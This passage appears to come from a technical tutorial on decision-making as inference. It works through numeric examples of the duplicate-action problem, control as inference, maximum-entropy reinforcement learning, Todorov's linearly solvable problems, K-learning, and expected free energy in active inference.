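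Applying a temperature to each token also gives a different distribution from applying it to whole replies. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely continuations can follow A, and only one can follow B. Each reply that starts with A has probability 0.06, compared with 0.4 for the reply that starts with B. At τ = 0.5, sampling token by token raises the probability of starting with A to 0.692. Applying the same temperature to whole replies lowers it to 0.184.

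### The duplicate-action problem

Suppose a commuter is indifferent between a red bus and a train and takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue, but the commuter doesn't care about colour. The softmax formula gives the red bus, the blue bus and the train equal weight, so each has probability 1/3. The probability of taking a bus rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the commuter has no new way to travel. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960.

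Changing β doesn't help when the actions have equal utility, because β multiplies the differences in utility, which are zero. When the utilities differ, duplicates can draw choices away from the best action. If "spread" appears twice at β = 1, the probability of "sure" falls from 0.611 to 0.440. This follows from Luce's axiom, which requires the odds between "sure" and each copy to stay the same.

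Random utility models can fix this problem by giving similar options correlated errors. If both buses have the same error, whenever one beats the train the other does too, and the train keeps its probability of 50 per cent. With partly correlated errors, the buses' combined probability lies between 50 and 67 per cent. Small (1984) developed such a model for options with a natural order, where neighbouring options have correlated errors. The analyst has to decide which options might be similar before fitting the model.

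Quantal response equilibrium has the same problem if the errors are independent. In the game of yielding and insisting, listing "yield" twice for both players raises the total equilibrium probability of yielding from 0.39 to 0.49 at β = 0.4. Correlating the errors of the two copies would again solve the problem. An entropy bonus for exploration also favours duplicates, unless the designer measures the entropy of the actions' effects rather than their labels.

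When an agent is penalized at a fixed rate for departing from a reference distribution, the choice of reference determines whether the problem is solved, as it did when the worst outcome was split into ten versions. A reference that gives the train 1/2 and each bus 1/4 solves it, but one that is uniform over the listed options reproduces it. The same applies to a prior over policies in active inference.

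Rational inattention needs no such adjustment if the commuter knows in advance that the two buses always have the same payoff. The commuter chooses P0 to maximise the average of λ log Σ P0(i) exp(v_i/λ), and only the buses' combined probability affects this sum. The best combined probability is therefore the same as for a single bus, and the commuter can divide it between the colours in any way.

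The repair also works for options that are similar but not identical. In Matějka and McKay's version, each bus is fast or slow with equal probability, a fast bus is worth 1, a slow one 0, and the train always 1/2. If the two buses always have the same speed, the commuter takes a bus 50 per cent of the time. If their speeds are independent, then at λ = 0.4 the commuter takes each bus with probability 42.5 per cent and the train with probability 15 per cent. The buses' higher combined probability makes sense because the second bus now provides another chance of a fast journey. A perfectly informed commuter, who takes the train only when both buses are slow, would take a bus 75 per cent of the time.

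In a language model, the problem depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose two answers are equally common in the training text, but one has a single wording and the other has two equally common wordings. The three wordings then have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. At τ = 1, each answer appears half the time, because the model has learned to divide the second answer's probability between its two wordings. The answer with one wording appears 67 per cent of the time at τ = 0.5 and 41 per cent of the time at τ = 2.

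## Sequential decisions as probabilistic inference

A robot or a game-playing program makes many choices in a row, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. Engineers usually model this as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). These transition probabilities are called the dynamics. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its utility is the sum of its rewards. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected utility.

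Control as inference turns sequential decision-making into a problem in Bayesian statistics. One assumes that the agent has succeeded and infers which actions it probably took. Emanuel Todorov, Bert Kappen and Marc Toussaint developed versions of the idea in the 2000s, and *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) brought them into a common framework.

### Conditioning on success

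Levine adds a yes-or-no variable to every step, which can be read as "success", and gives it the probability

P(success | s, a) = exp(βr(s,a)).

A probability can't exceed one, so no reward can be positive. If some are, subtracting the highest possible reward from all rewards fixes this without changing any preferences, as long as every trajectory has the same number of steps. The exponential makes the probability of succeeding at every step depend only on the total reward, because exp(βr₁) × exp(βr₂) = exp(β(r₁ + r₂)).

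The agent starts with a reference policy p0, usually uniform. Together with the dynamics, p0 gives every trajectory a prior probability, and Bayes' theorem then gives

p(trajectory | success at every step) ∝ p(trajectory) exp(β × total reward).

The agent's new policy is the posterior probability of each action in its current state. If the dynamics are deterministic and p0 is uniform, the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest total reward, and the others are exponentially less probable.

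Conditioning on success can disagree with expected utility when the best outcome is available only through a gamble. In the running example, it still favoured "sure", because no action can succeed more often than one that guarantees the best outcome.

Suppose the agent chooses once between a sure reward of 1 and a lottery that pays 3 or −2 with equal probability. The lottery's expected reward is 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the sure reward. Let β = 1 and let p0 be uniform. Subtracting 3 from every reward and exponentiating gives success probabilities of 0.135 for the sure reward, 1 for winning the lottery and 0.007 for losing it. In 10,000 trials of each option, the sure reward succeeds 1,353 times on average. The lottery succeeds in all of its 5,000 wins and in 34 of its 5,000 losses. Of the 6,387 successes, 5,034 come from the lottery, so an agent that conditions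 on success takes the lottery with probability 0.79. A softmax over expected utilities takes the sure reward with probability 0.62.

| β | Probability of lottery, conditioning on success | Probability of lottery, softmax over expected utilities |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.788 | 0.378 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.076 |

Raising β brings an ordinary softmax agent closer to expected utility maximisation, but here it increases the disagreement, and in the limit the agent always takes the lottery. As before, the agent also ignores disasters. It would take the lottery with probability 0.787 even if the bad outcome paid −1,000 instead of −2.

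### How the posterior alters the dynamics

To see the cause, write o for the outcome. The posterior probability of an action and an outcome together is proportional to p0(a) p(o|a) exp(βr(o)). Summing over outcomes gives the policy:

p(a | success) ∝ p0(a) Σ p(o|a) exp(βr(o)).

The agent therefore averages exp(βr), whereas expected utility averages r. This average is 2.718 for the sure reward and (20.086 + 0.135)/2 = 10.110 for the lottery. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives certainty equivalents of 1 for the sure reward and 2.314 for the lottery. This agent is the optimistic counterpart of the pessimist who valued "spread" with a negative β. The lottery's variance raises its certainty equivalent above its expected reward, and the agent prefers the lottery to the sure reward whenever β exceeds 0.164.

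Dividing the joint posterior by the policy leaves the posterior probabilities of the outcomes:

p(o | a, success) ∝ p(o|a) exp(βr(o)).

For the lottery, this gives winning a probability of 0.993. That correctly describes how often successful players had won, but it is a poor basis for a decision because choosing the lottery leaves the chance of winning at one half.

The variational free energy shows the same error as an optimisation. Let q(a) and q(o|a) be trial distributions over actions and outcomes. With the reference function p0(a) p(o|a) exp(βr(o)), the free energy is

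F(q) = KL(q(a)‖p0(a)) + Σ q(a) KL(q(o|a)‖p(o|a)) − β × (expected reward under q).

The search may change both distributions. The middle term penalizes assuming that the environment behaves differently from how it does, but the penalty is finite, so a higher expected reward can outweigh it. For the lottery, changing the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.993 raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 2.967 and adds a penalty of 0.653. Subtracting the penalty from the new expected reward gives the certainty equivalent, 2.314.

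Levine describes this as an agent that has some control over the dynamics and is penalized for using it. The agent would first remove the unlikely but very bad results of a risky action, because this requires only a small change in the probabilities. In most practical problems the agent has no such control, and Levine warns that the resulting policies can have disastrous outcomes.

One could avoid the exponential by making the success probability linear in reward. For the single choice, it could be (r + 2)/5, which runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The sure reward then succeeds with probability 0.6 and the lottery with probability 0.5. Such success probabilities rank actions by expected reward, so an agent that takes the action most likely to succeed would choose correctly, although conditioning on success would still give the lottery a probability of 0.455. With several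 steps, however, the product of linear success probabilities is no longer a function of the total reward. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, mention that an extra variable that selects one of the rewards would avoid this problem, but they keep the exponential because the selector would complicate the analysis.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

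Levine's repair is to forbid the search from changing the dynamics. Setting q(o|a) equal to p(o|a) makes the middle term of the free energy zero and leaves

F(q) = KL(q(a)‖p0(a)) − β Σ q(a) EU(a).

The distribution that minimizes the objective is a softmax over expected utilities, so the probability of choosing the lottery falls to 0.378. Multiplying the objective by −τ gives the utility-information free energy for the choice of action.

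Over many steps, the same restriction gives maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The agent maximises the expected sum of

r(s,a) − τ KL(π(·|s)‖p0(·|s)),

where π is its policy. When p0 is uniform, the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus, which gives the method its name.

A maximum-entropy agent's objective includes only the entropy of its own choices. The dynamics appear in both the distribution that the agent produces and the one it tries to match, so their contributions cancel. For the earlier KL minimiser, which matched a distribution over outcomes, the objective also included entropy from the environment. That agent would score the lottery at 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193 and prefer it to the sure reward, though for a different reason from the agent that conditions on success. A maximum-entropy agent would not add the 0.693.

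The best policy can be found by working backwards from the last step. At that step, the agent faces a single choice, whose solution is a softmax and whose worth is the soft value. At any earlier step, it adds the expected soft value of the next state to the immediate reward and solves the same kind of choice again. This procedure is the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

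V(s) = τ log Σ p0(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a))

π(a|s) = p0(a|s) exp(β[Q(s,a) − V(s)]).

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, not a predicted distribution. The ordinary Bellman equations, which give the policy with the highest expected reward, use the maximum of Q in place of the second line. Conditioning on success instead changes the first line, replacing the average of V with τ log Σ p(s′|s,a) exp(βV(s′)).

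In a two-step example, the error spreads to an earlier choice. Before choosing between the sure reward and the lottery, the agent can leave with a reward of 1.2. The soft Bellman equations give the later choice a soft value of 0.781, and at β = 1 the agent goes on to it with probability 0.40. If the agent conditions on success, the later choice appears to be worth 1.859, and the agent goes on with probability 0.66. An agent that maximises expected reward would leave, since going on gives an expected reward of at most 1.

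The logarithm of the average of exp(βr) over all the agent's possible actions is the log evidence, which is 1.859 for the later choice. The maximum-entropy policy reaches 0.781, and the gap of 1.078 is the KL divergence between the distribution that the policy produces and the true posterior. Levine calls the repair structured variational inference, because the policy is the closest match to the posterior among distributions that leave the dynamics unchanged. Unlike most approximations in statistics, this one is better than the exact posterior for choosing actions.

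Holding the dynamics fixed also matters for discounting, the common practice of multiplying future rewards by a factor γ below one at each step. Levine interprets γ as the probability that the process continues and 1 − γ as the probability that it ends with no further reward. If γ = 0.9 and the next state is worth 3, the discounted value is 2.7. If the dynamics were not held fixed, conditioning on success would also change the chance of continuing and raise the value to 2.90 at β = 1.

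Large problems have too many states to list, so engineers train a neural network to represent the policy. Levine shows that, for a uniform reference, the only change needed to the policy gradient, a standard training method, is to subtract τ log π(a|s) from each reward. As a result, an action the policy takes often earns less than a rare one with the same reward.

### Todorov's linearly solvable case

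In one family of problems the exponential average is correct even though the environment is random. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), lets the agent choose the probabilities of the next state directly. Left alone, the system moves from s to s′ with probability p0(s′|s), its passive dynamics. The agent can replace these probabilities with others, u(s′|s), at a cost of τ KL(u‖p0). The trade-off at each step is the familiar one between utility and a KL penalty, so the value of a state is

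V(s) = r(s) + τ log Σ p0(s′|s) exp(βV(s′)).

Now let z(s) = exp(βV(s)), which is often called the desirability of the state. Multiplying the equation by β and exponentiating gives

z(s) = exp(βr(s)) Σ p0(s′|s) z(s′).

This equation is linear in z, so it can be solved with linear algebra. A Bellman equation normally contains a maximum over actions and has to be solved by repeated approximation. The best transition probabilities are proportional to p0(s′|s) z(s′).

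For example, suppose that a corridor has two rooms, A and B, and an exit beyond B. Each step inside costs 1, and β = 1. The passive dynamics take the agent from A to B half the time and leave it in A otherwise. From B they take it to the exit or back to A with equal probability. With z = 1 at the exit, the equations are

z(A) = 0.368 × [½ z(A) + ½ z(B)]

z(B) = 0.368 × [½ z(A) + ½].

They give z(A) = 0.043 and z(B) = 0.192, so the value of room A is −3.14 and the value of room B is −1.65. The agent should move from A to B with probability 0.82 and from B to the exit with probability 0.96.

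If the lottery were a problem of this kind, the agent could achieve the value of 2.314 by raising the chance of winning to 0.993, at a penalty of 0.653. Whether to average exp(βr) or r therefore depends on whether the agent can influence the randomness. A motor that pushes against random disturbances may fit Todorov's assumption reasonably well, but a lottery player can't influence a fair draw. The soft Bellman equations account for this by averaging V before exponentiating it, so they are not linear in z.

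### Which type of inference is planning?

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues found that researchers had used the name "planning as inference" for different kinds of inference, all of which can be applied to the same probabilistic model. Marginal inference, which includes conditioning on success, sums over all trajectories. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single most probable trajectory. Marginal MAP finds the fixed sequence of actions that is most likely to succeed, after summing over everything the environment might do. Gottwald and Braun draw a related distinction between models in which actions are random variables to be inferred and models in which they are parameters that the agent sets.

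None of these is quite the same as planning in a random environment, because a plan can specify different actions for different events. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land, then earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 for naming the other. A policy that names whichever side it sees always earns 1, while a fixed action is right only half the time.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues therefore define planning inference as a search over policies for the highest value of

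(1/λ) log E[exp(λ × total reward)],

where λ is a positive risk parameter (unrelated to the price of information, which had the same letter in the discussion of rational inattention). At λ = 1, the coin problem has the following values:

| Type of inference | Value |
|---|---:|
| MAP | 0.307 |
| Marginal, uniform prior over actions | 0.620 |
| Marginal MAP | 0.620 |
| Planning | 1.000 |
| Marginal, no prior over actions | 1.313 |

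In general, only planning inference gives the value of the best policy. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that marginal MAP never exceeds the planning value and is at least as close to it as MAP or marginal inference with a uniform prior. However, marginal MAP can be intractable even in simple models. If the dynamics are deterministic, the agent has no random outcomes to react to, so MAP, marginal MAP and planning give the same value.

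All of these problems can be written as a free energy with the same energy term but different entropy terms. Ordinary variational inference subtracts the entropy of the whole trajectory from the energy. This entropy has one part for the agent's choices in each state and another for what the environment does after each choice. Planning inference subtracts only the environment's part, so the agent gains nothing by randomising and the best policy can be deterministic.

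In control as inference, β determines both an agent's attitude to risk and the randomness of its choices. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues separate the two by adding a bonus for policy entropy with its own temperature, here τ, alongside the risk parameter λ. For a single decision, the policy is then a softmax at temperature τ over certainty equivalents computed with λ. Their result covers values of τ up to 1/λ, where it coincides with marginal inference.

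| Method | λ | τ | Worth of the lottery | Probability of the lottery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conditioning on success | 1 | 1 | 2.314 | 0.788 |
| Planning with exponential utility | 1 | 0 | 2.314 | 1 |
| Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning | near 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.378 |
| Expected reward | near 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent in the second row satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with exp(λr) as its utility function. Its choice of the lottery is coherent, but it reflects different preferences from those the rewards were meant to express.

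Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested the theory on problems where the state has many parts and exact planning is usually impossible. They developed an approximate method, value belief propagation, which repeatedly passes summaries of probabilities between neighbouring parts of the model. On 5,000 small artificial problems with known exact answers, it outperformed all the other types of inference when the dynamics were highly random. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because approximation errors then mattered more than the type of inference.

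They also built a problem in which the agent can reduce its need to react to events only by giving up reward. Value belief propagation kept the full reward of 1. A method based on marginal MAP earned 0.33 because it gave up reward to avoid situations that its fixed plans could not handle, even though it replanned after every step and could have reacted in practice.

The new method's advantage was smaller on six sets of problems from a 2011 planning competition. It was competitive with the best existing methods on the four sets with almost deterministic dynamics, and it clearly outperformed the marginal MAP method on the two more random sets. The competition problems were all less random than the artificial problems on which the new method had dominated, so they only partly test the theory's central prediction.

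### The planning correction and expected reward

Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, restate this scheme in terms of what one has to add to the variational free energy. Marginal inference needs no addition. Planning needs the entropy of the policy at each step,

Σ H(q(a|s)), summed over the steps.

Adding this term cancels the part of the trajectory's entropy that comes from the agent's choices, which leaves planning inference.

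In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about the correction. They write the rewards as a preference distribution over states, proportional to exp(r), and say that the corrected free energy equals the cross-entropy between predicted and preferred states, plus a constant. Minimising the corrected free energy would then be equivalent to maximising expected reward. They call this cross-entropy planning.

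The claim holds only if the dynamics are held fixed or are deterministic. For a single choice with a uniform prior over actions, the corrected free energy is, up to a constant,

Σ q(a) [KL(q(o|a)‖p(o|a)) + H(q(o|a),P)].

The second term is the cross-entropy, but the first term is constant only if q(o|a) is fixed. At β = 1, the preference distribution over the three possible rewards gives a cross-entropy of 2.133 for the sure reward and 2.633 for the lottery, so an agent that minimises cross-entropy takes the sure reward. If the search may also change the dynamics, it assigns the lottery a 0.993 chance of winning. The lottery's cross-entropy then appears to be 0.166, and adding the KL penalty of 0.653 gives 0.819, which is still below the sure reward's 2.133. The agent therefore takes the lottery with certainty, whereas before the correction it chose randomly and took the sure reward 21 per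 cent of the time.

The paper's appendices support this. The derivation starts from the exponential utility of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, and it describes the result as minimising cross-entropy "along with the dynamics and entropy terms", which do not appear in the main text's equation. According to the appendix, different values of λ also correspond to different attitudes to risk, which would be impossible if every value led to the maximum expected reward. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues state the condition explicitly. In their proof, the penalty for changing the dynamics is the KL divergence divided by λ, so the penalty becomes large enough to rule out any change only in the limit where λ approaches zero.

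The correction is still useful because it makes that limit attainable. Without it, lowering β removes the bias towards risk but also makes the policy uniform. At β = 0.1, an agent that conditions on success takes the lottery with probability 0.495. With the correction and λ = 0.1, the lottery's certainty equivalent is 0.809, and the agent always takes the sure reward. In the competition problems, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues used a small positive λ for value belief propagation, because setting it to zero can make the calculation degenerate. Nuijten and colleagues then add terms that reward gathering information, which lead to active inference.

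### Uncertainty about the environment

All of these methods assume that the agent knows the dynamics and the rewards, but in reinforcement learning it usually has to learn them. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that the usual form of control as inference leaves out the agent's uncertainty about its environment. They argue that it treats success as the thing to be inferred, although the agent's real statistical problem is to learn what its environment is like.

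The lottery can illustrate the objection. Suppose the agent will make the same choice ten times, and a second machine pays either 3 every time or −2 every time, which the agent considers equally likely. The expected reward for one play of this machine is 0.5, the same as for the lottery. But the agent learns which kind of machine it is after one play, so it can keep playing if the machine pays 3 and switch to the sure reward if it pays −2. The expected total for this plan is ½ × 30 + ½ × (−2 + 9) = 18.5. Always taking the sure reward gives 10, and playing the lottery ten times gives an expected total of 5.

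A maximum-entropy agent that plans with its average estimate of 0.5 treats the unknown machine and the lottery the same, playing either one with probability 0.378. The entropy bonus makes the agent try actions without regard to what it would learn from them. If a reward requires twenty correct choices in a row between two actions, an agent that chooses at random finds it about once in a million attempts.

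As a remedy, O'Donoghue and colleagues favour K-learning, which O'Donoghue proposed in 2018. It keeps the softmax policy but changes its input values. The agent averages the exponential of an action's value over its beliefs about that value. At β = 1, the unknown machine gets a value of 2.314 and a probability of 0.788. The lottery, whose odds the agent knows, keeps its value of 0.5 and its probability of 0.378. Once the agent has played the unknown machine, the probability of playing it again rises to 0.881 if it paid 3 and falls to 0.047 if it paid −2.

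K-learning thus uses the same exponential average that made the agent too optimistic about the lottery. That was a mistake because the lottery's odds stay the same however often the agent plays. But optimism about an unknown machine leads the agent to test it, and the test corrects the optimism if it was misplaced.

O'Donoghue and colleagues relate K-learning to Thompson sampling, an older method in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. With these beliefs, a Thompson sampling agent plays the unknown machine half the time at first and never plays the lottery. Its randomness comes from its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, so it disappears as the agent learns, whereas a softmax policy with a fixed temperature stays random.

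Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue later returned to the success variable in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023). They consider the probability, given the agent's beliefs about its environment, that the optimal policy would visit a given state and take a given action there. In the single choice between the sure reward and one of the machines, the machine is the better option with probability ½ if it is the unknown machine and 0 if it is the lottery. These probabilities are intractable in larger problems, so their method uses a variational approximation. The optimisation problem remains convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

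## Active inference and expected free energy

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues built on the idea that living things minimise free energy. In perception, the agent looks for beliefs that explain an observation it already has, and variational free energy scores those beliefs. When the agent compares plans, it can only predict what each plan will lead it to observe. Theorists therefore score plans by a different quantity, expected free energy, and the agent favours plans with low values.

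### Definition and decompositions

Let Q be the agent's predictions if it follows a plan, s the hidden state of the world, o the observation, and P the distribution of observations that the agent prefers. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, gives the definition that most of the literature uses:

G = H(Q(o),P) − I(o;s).

Here I(o;s) is again the mutual information between observation and state, or the expected information gain:

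I(o;s) = Σ Q(o) KL(Q(s|o)‖Q(s)).

It measures how far, on average, the observation will move the agent's beliefs about the state. If P is proportional to exp(βU), the earlier formula for the cross-entropy gives

G = log Z − β × EU − I(o;s).

The cross-entropy equals −β times expected utility (EU), plus the constant log Z. Minimising G is therefore the same as maximising EU + τI(o;s), so the agent values each nat of expected information at τ units of utility.

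The mutual information is also the agent's uncertainty about the observation minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the state. Substituting this into the definition gives

G = H(Q(o),P) − H(Q(o)) + average over s of H(Q(o|s))

= KL(Q(o)‖P) + average over s of H(Q(o|s)).

Active inference researchers call the KL divergence the risk and the remaining entropy the ambiguity.

As before, the result of "spread" may or may not reveal a hidden state. In one version, a machine is in one of three states at random, and a display shows which one. In the other, the machine's state is already known, and a faulty display shows one of three readings at random. At β = 1, the scores are as follows.

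| Action | Cross-entropy | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Sure" | 0.408 | 0 | 0.408 | 0 | 0.408 |
| "Spread", random state, perfect display | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| "Spread", known state, random display | 0.858 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.857 | 0.858 |

The two versions of "spread" have the same predicted observations and expected utility, yet the agent prefers only one of them to "sure". Its choice depends on whether the modeler assigns the randomness to the state or to the display.

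If the agent always observes the state exactly, ambiguity is zero for every plan. The expected free energy then equals the KL divergence, so the agent behaves like the KL minimiser described earlier, including its preference for coin tosses. At β = 1 it chooses "spread", giving up 0.45 units of expected utility for 0.857 nats of information about an outcome it can no longer change.

### Preferences over states

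Some papers define the risk over states instead of observations. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, use

G = KL(Q(s)‖P(s)) + ambiguity − novelty.

Novelty is the information that the agent expects to gain about fixed but unknown parameters, such as the layout of a maze.

Leaving novelty aside, the two versions differ whenever observations are imperfect. Suppose that the preferences over observations are those that follow from the preferences over states. The chain rule for KL divergence then gives

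KL(Q(s)‖P(s)) = KL(Q(o)‖P(o)) + Σ Q(o) KL(Q(s|o)‖P(s|o)),

so the risk over states is never smaller than the risk over observations. For example, suppose that a lamp reports correctly 80 per cent of the time whether a machine works, and that the agent's target gives a working machine probability 0.9. The target probability of a "working" signal is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. For a plan that leaves the machine working with probability 0.5, the risk is 0.511 over states and 0.131 over observations. If the lamp were right only half the time, every plan would have zero risk over observations, and an agent that scored observations would have no reason to repair the machine.

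Scoring states penalizes ambiguous observations even when the agent already knows what state it will be in. Suppose that plan A leads for certain to a state with utility 2, where a broken display shows one of three readings at random, and plan B leads for certain to a state with utility 1, where the display works. At β = 1, plan A scores 0.408 + 1.099 = 1.506 (after rounding) and plan B scores 1.408. The agent chooses plan B because its score is lower, and so gives up one unit of utility for a clearer display from which it learns nothing.

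### When expected utility returns

Expected free energy ranks plans by expected utility if they all offer the same information gain, as when the agent knows the current state and its actions have deterministic effects, so all the randomness is in its sensors. The rankings can also agree when preferences are sharp, because the information gain can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible observations, while β times a difference in expected utility grows without limit as β increases. With full observability, the agent switches from "spread" to "sure" at β = 1.90, as the KL minimiser did. However, when two plans have equal expected utility, the more informative one ranks higher at every finite β.

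Sajid and colleagues described two limiting cases in *Active Inference, Bayesian Optimal Design, and Expected Utility* (2021). If the agent has no preferences, so that P is uniform, the cross-entropy is the same for every plan and the agent only seeks information, like a statistician designing an experiment to learn as much as possible. Removing the ambiguity and the entropy of the outcomes from the score leaves only the cross-entropy, so the agent maximizes expected utility.

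*Reward Maximization Through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa et al., 2023) examines when active inference agents take the actions that maximise reward. The standard scheme can produce these actions when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further, because the scheme scores fixed sequences of actions and doesn't account for the agent's ability to react to what it observes. A recursive version called sophisticated inference, in which the agent predicts how its beliefs will change and what it will then do, can maximise reward over any finite number of steps.

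The Reactivity Maze, one of the tests run by Nuijten and colleagues, shows this difference. One goal gives a reward of 1, another gives −1, and a safe exit gives 0.33. A cue reveals which goal gives 1, but after visiting it the agent lands in a random place, so its best next move depends on where it lands. Over 200 episodes, an agent using standard expected free energy planning visited the cue 66 per cent of the time and received an average reward of 0.56, while one using sophisticated inference visited it every time and averaged 0.96.

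### Whether the score follows from variational free energy

The name suggests that G is the average variational free energy that the agent will have once its observations arrive, but that average is a different quantity. As in the farmer's problem, the lowest variational free energy after an observation o is −log P(o), where P(o) is the probability that the model gives to o. Averaging this minimum over the predicted observations gives

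−Σ Q(o) log P(o) = H(Q(o),P).

This is the cross-entropy, with no term for information gain. An agent that minimised it would maximise expected utility.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley raised this problem in 2021 in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* They extended variational free energy to future observations and found that the expected free energy equals this extension minus the information gain. Exploration therefore comes from the subtracted information gain, not from minimising free energy over the future. They also argued that their extension discourages exploration, because one way of splitting it contains the information gain as a penalty. But that conclusion depends on the split. With exact posteriors and preferences over observations, the whole expression is the cross-entropy, which neither rewards nor penalises information for its own sake.

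Kenny traces the usual derivation to two approximations. One sets Q(s|o) equal to Q(s), which means that observations don't change the agent's beliefs. The other replaces the model's joint probability of state and observation with Q(s|o)P(o). The first undermines the result, because the information gain would be zero if beliefs never changed. In the fully observed example, this would remove the 0.857 nats that make "spread" attractive.

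Without the approximations, Kenny finds that the expected variational free energy is

KL(Q(s)‖P(s)) + H(Q(o)),

provided that the agent predicts observations from states in the same way as its model. For the fully observed example, this gives 0.408 for "sure" and 0.001 + 0.857 = 0.858 for "spread", which are the cross-entropies again. Kenny does not recommend this score, however. In Kenny's own account, the agent minimises the KL divergence alone, for perception and action alike, and expected free energy is unnecessary.

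Kenny describes the entropy that separates the two scores as a regulariser, a term that guards against overfitting. The entropy doesn't affect the agent's beliefs about policies if the agent compares a single shared prediction with its model of each policy. But if each action has its own predictions, as "sure" and "spread" do, removing the entropy changes the agent's choice from "sure" to "spread". Kenny also suggests comparing policies with the forward divergence, KL(P‖Q), which requires less computation. Under that rule "sure" would again have an infinite score.

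The different formulas for expected free energy also don't all follow from one well-founded definition. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion et al., 2024) gives a definition that yields all four common formulas, but nobody has justified it, and it restricts what an agent can prefer. With the 80 per cent lamp, for example, the target probability of a "working" signal has to lie between 0.2 and 0.8, since no state of the machine could produce any other frequency. Another definition has a known justification but yields only two of the formulas, neither of which includes information gain.

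A common way around the problem is to build expected free energy, G, into the prior, so that the agent starts out expecting to follow each plan with probability proportional to exp(−G). Ordinary variational inference then favours plans with low G, but only because the prior already favoured them. Gottwald and Braun's objection about a shifting reference function applies here too. G depends on the agent's predictions, so if the search changes those predictions, it also changes the prior they are measured against.

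### Epistemic priors

Nuijten and colleagues offer a more elaborate answer, refining a construction that de Vries and colleagues proposed in 2025. They multiply the agent's model and preferences by three further factors, called epistemic priors, and minimise the variational free energy of the product. The factors are

- exp(entropy of the predicted states), for each plan
- exp(−ambiguity), for each sequence of states
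- exp(KL divergence of the agent's new beliefs about the parameters from its old ones), for each combination of states and observations.

The variational free energy then equals the average of G over plans plus a complexity term, which measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from its model.

For "sure" and "spread" with full observability, only the entropy factor matters. Suppose the two actions are equally likely in advance and the agent keeps its predictions equal to the model's. At β = 1, the preferences alone would again give "sure" a probability of 0.611. The epistemic prior multiplies the weight of "spread" by exp(0.857) = 2.356 and leaves the weight of "sure" unchanged. This lowers the probability of "sure" to 0.400, the same as under a softmax over −G.

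The algebra is correct, but it doesn't explain why an agent should minimise G. The epistemic priors depend on q, the distribution that the agent is searching for, and any score can be written as a variational free energy if the priors may depend on q. An earlier example turned the free energy into a multiple of expected utility by putting q into the reference function, and the same cancellation works for any other average under q. It would also work for an agent that avoids information, with the sign of the novelty term reversed. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the priors to produce the expected free energy rather than as plausible beliefs.

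The construction does have practical benefits. The search returns a policy that can react to the state, whereas standard methods return a fixed plan, and it can use approximations that statisticians developed for large problems. In the Reactivity Maze, the method visited the cue in every episode and earned the maximum reward of 1. In a simpler T-shaped maze, where a cue shows which arm holds the reward, it succeeded in all 200 episodes. Two versions without epistemic priors never visited the cue and succeeded in 48 and 52 per cent of episodes.

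One of those versions uses the planning correction from the previous section. Its average reward in the Reactivity Maze was only 0.18, although the safe exit always gives a reward of 0.33. An agent that maximised expected reward would have averaged at least 0.33. A likely reason for the shortfall is the optimism seen in the lottery. At β = 1, an even chance of 1 or −1 has an expected reward of zero but a certainty equivalent of 0.434 under the exponential average, which makes guessing look better than the exit.

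The epistemic priors made little difference in DoorKey, a larger task where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only nearby squares. The agent succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes both with and without them. It took 30.7 steps on average with them and 27.3 without. The agent finds the key and the door while moving around, so it doesn't need a separate reason to look for information.

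### From priors to entropy corrections

Nuijten and colleagues, in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, remove the moving priors by writing out their effect on the objective. Let s′ be the state that follows s after action a, and θ the unknown parameters. At each step, the variational free energy gains

2H(o|s,θ) − H(s′|s,a) − H(o|s),

where all the entropies are averages under the agent's predictions. One copy of H(o|s,θ) penalises ambiguity. The other, minus H(o|s), is the negative of the novelty. They then add the planning correction.

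This partly answers Gottwald and Braun, since the objective is now a definite function of q. But it is a variational free energy plus terms that someone chose to add, rather than a variational free energy with a fixed reference function. The opposite signs also make the search harder, because it has to minimise over some quantities while maximising over others. The usual convergence guarantees don't apply, and the researchers had to slow down the updates by an amount they tuned for each method and task.

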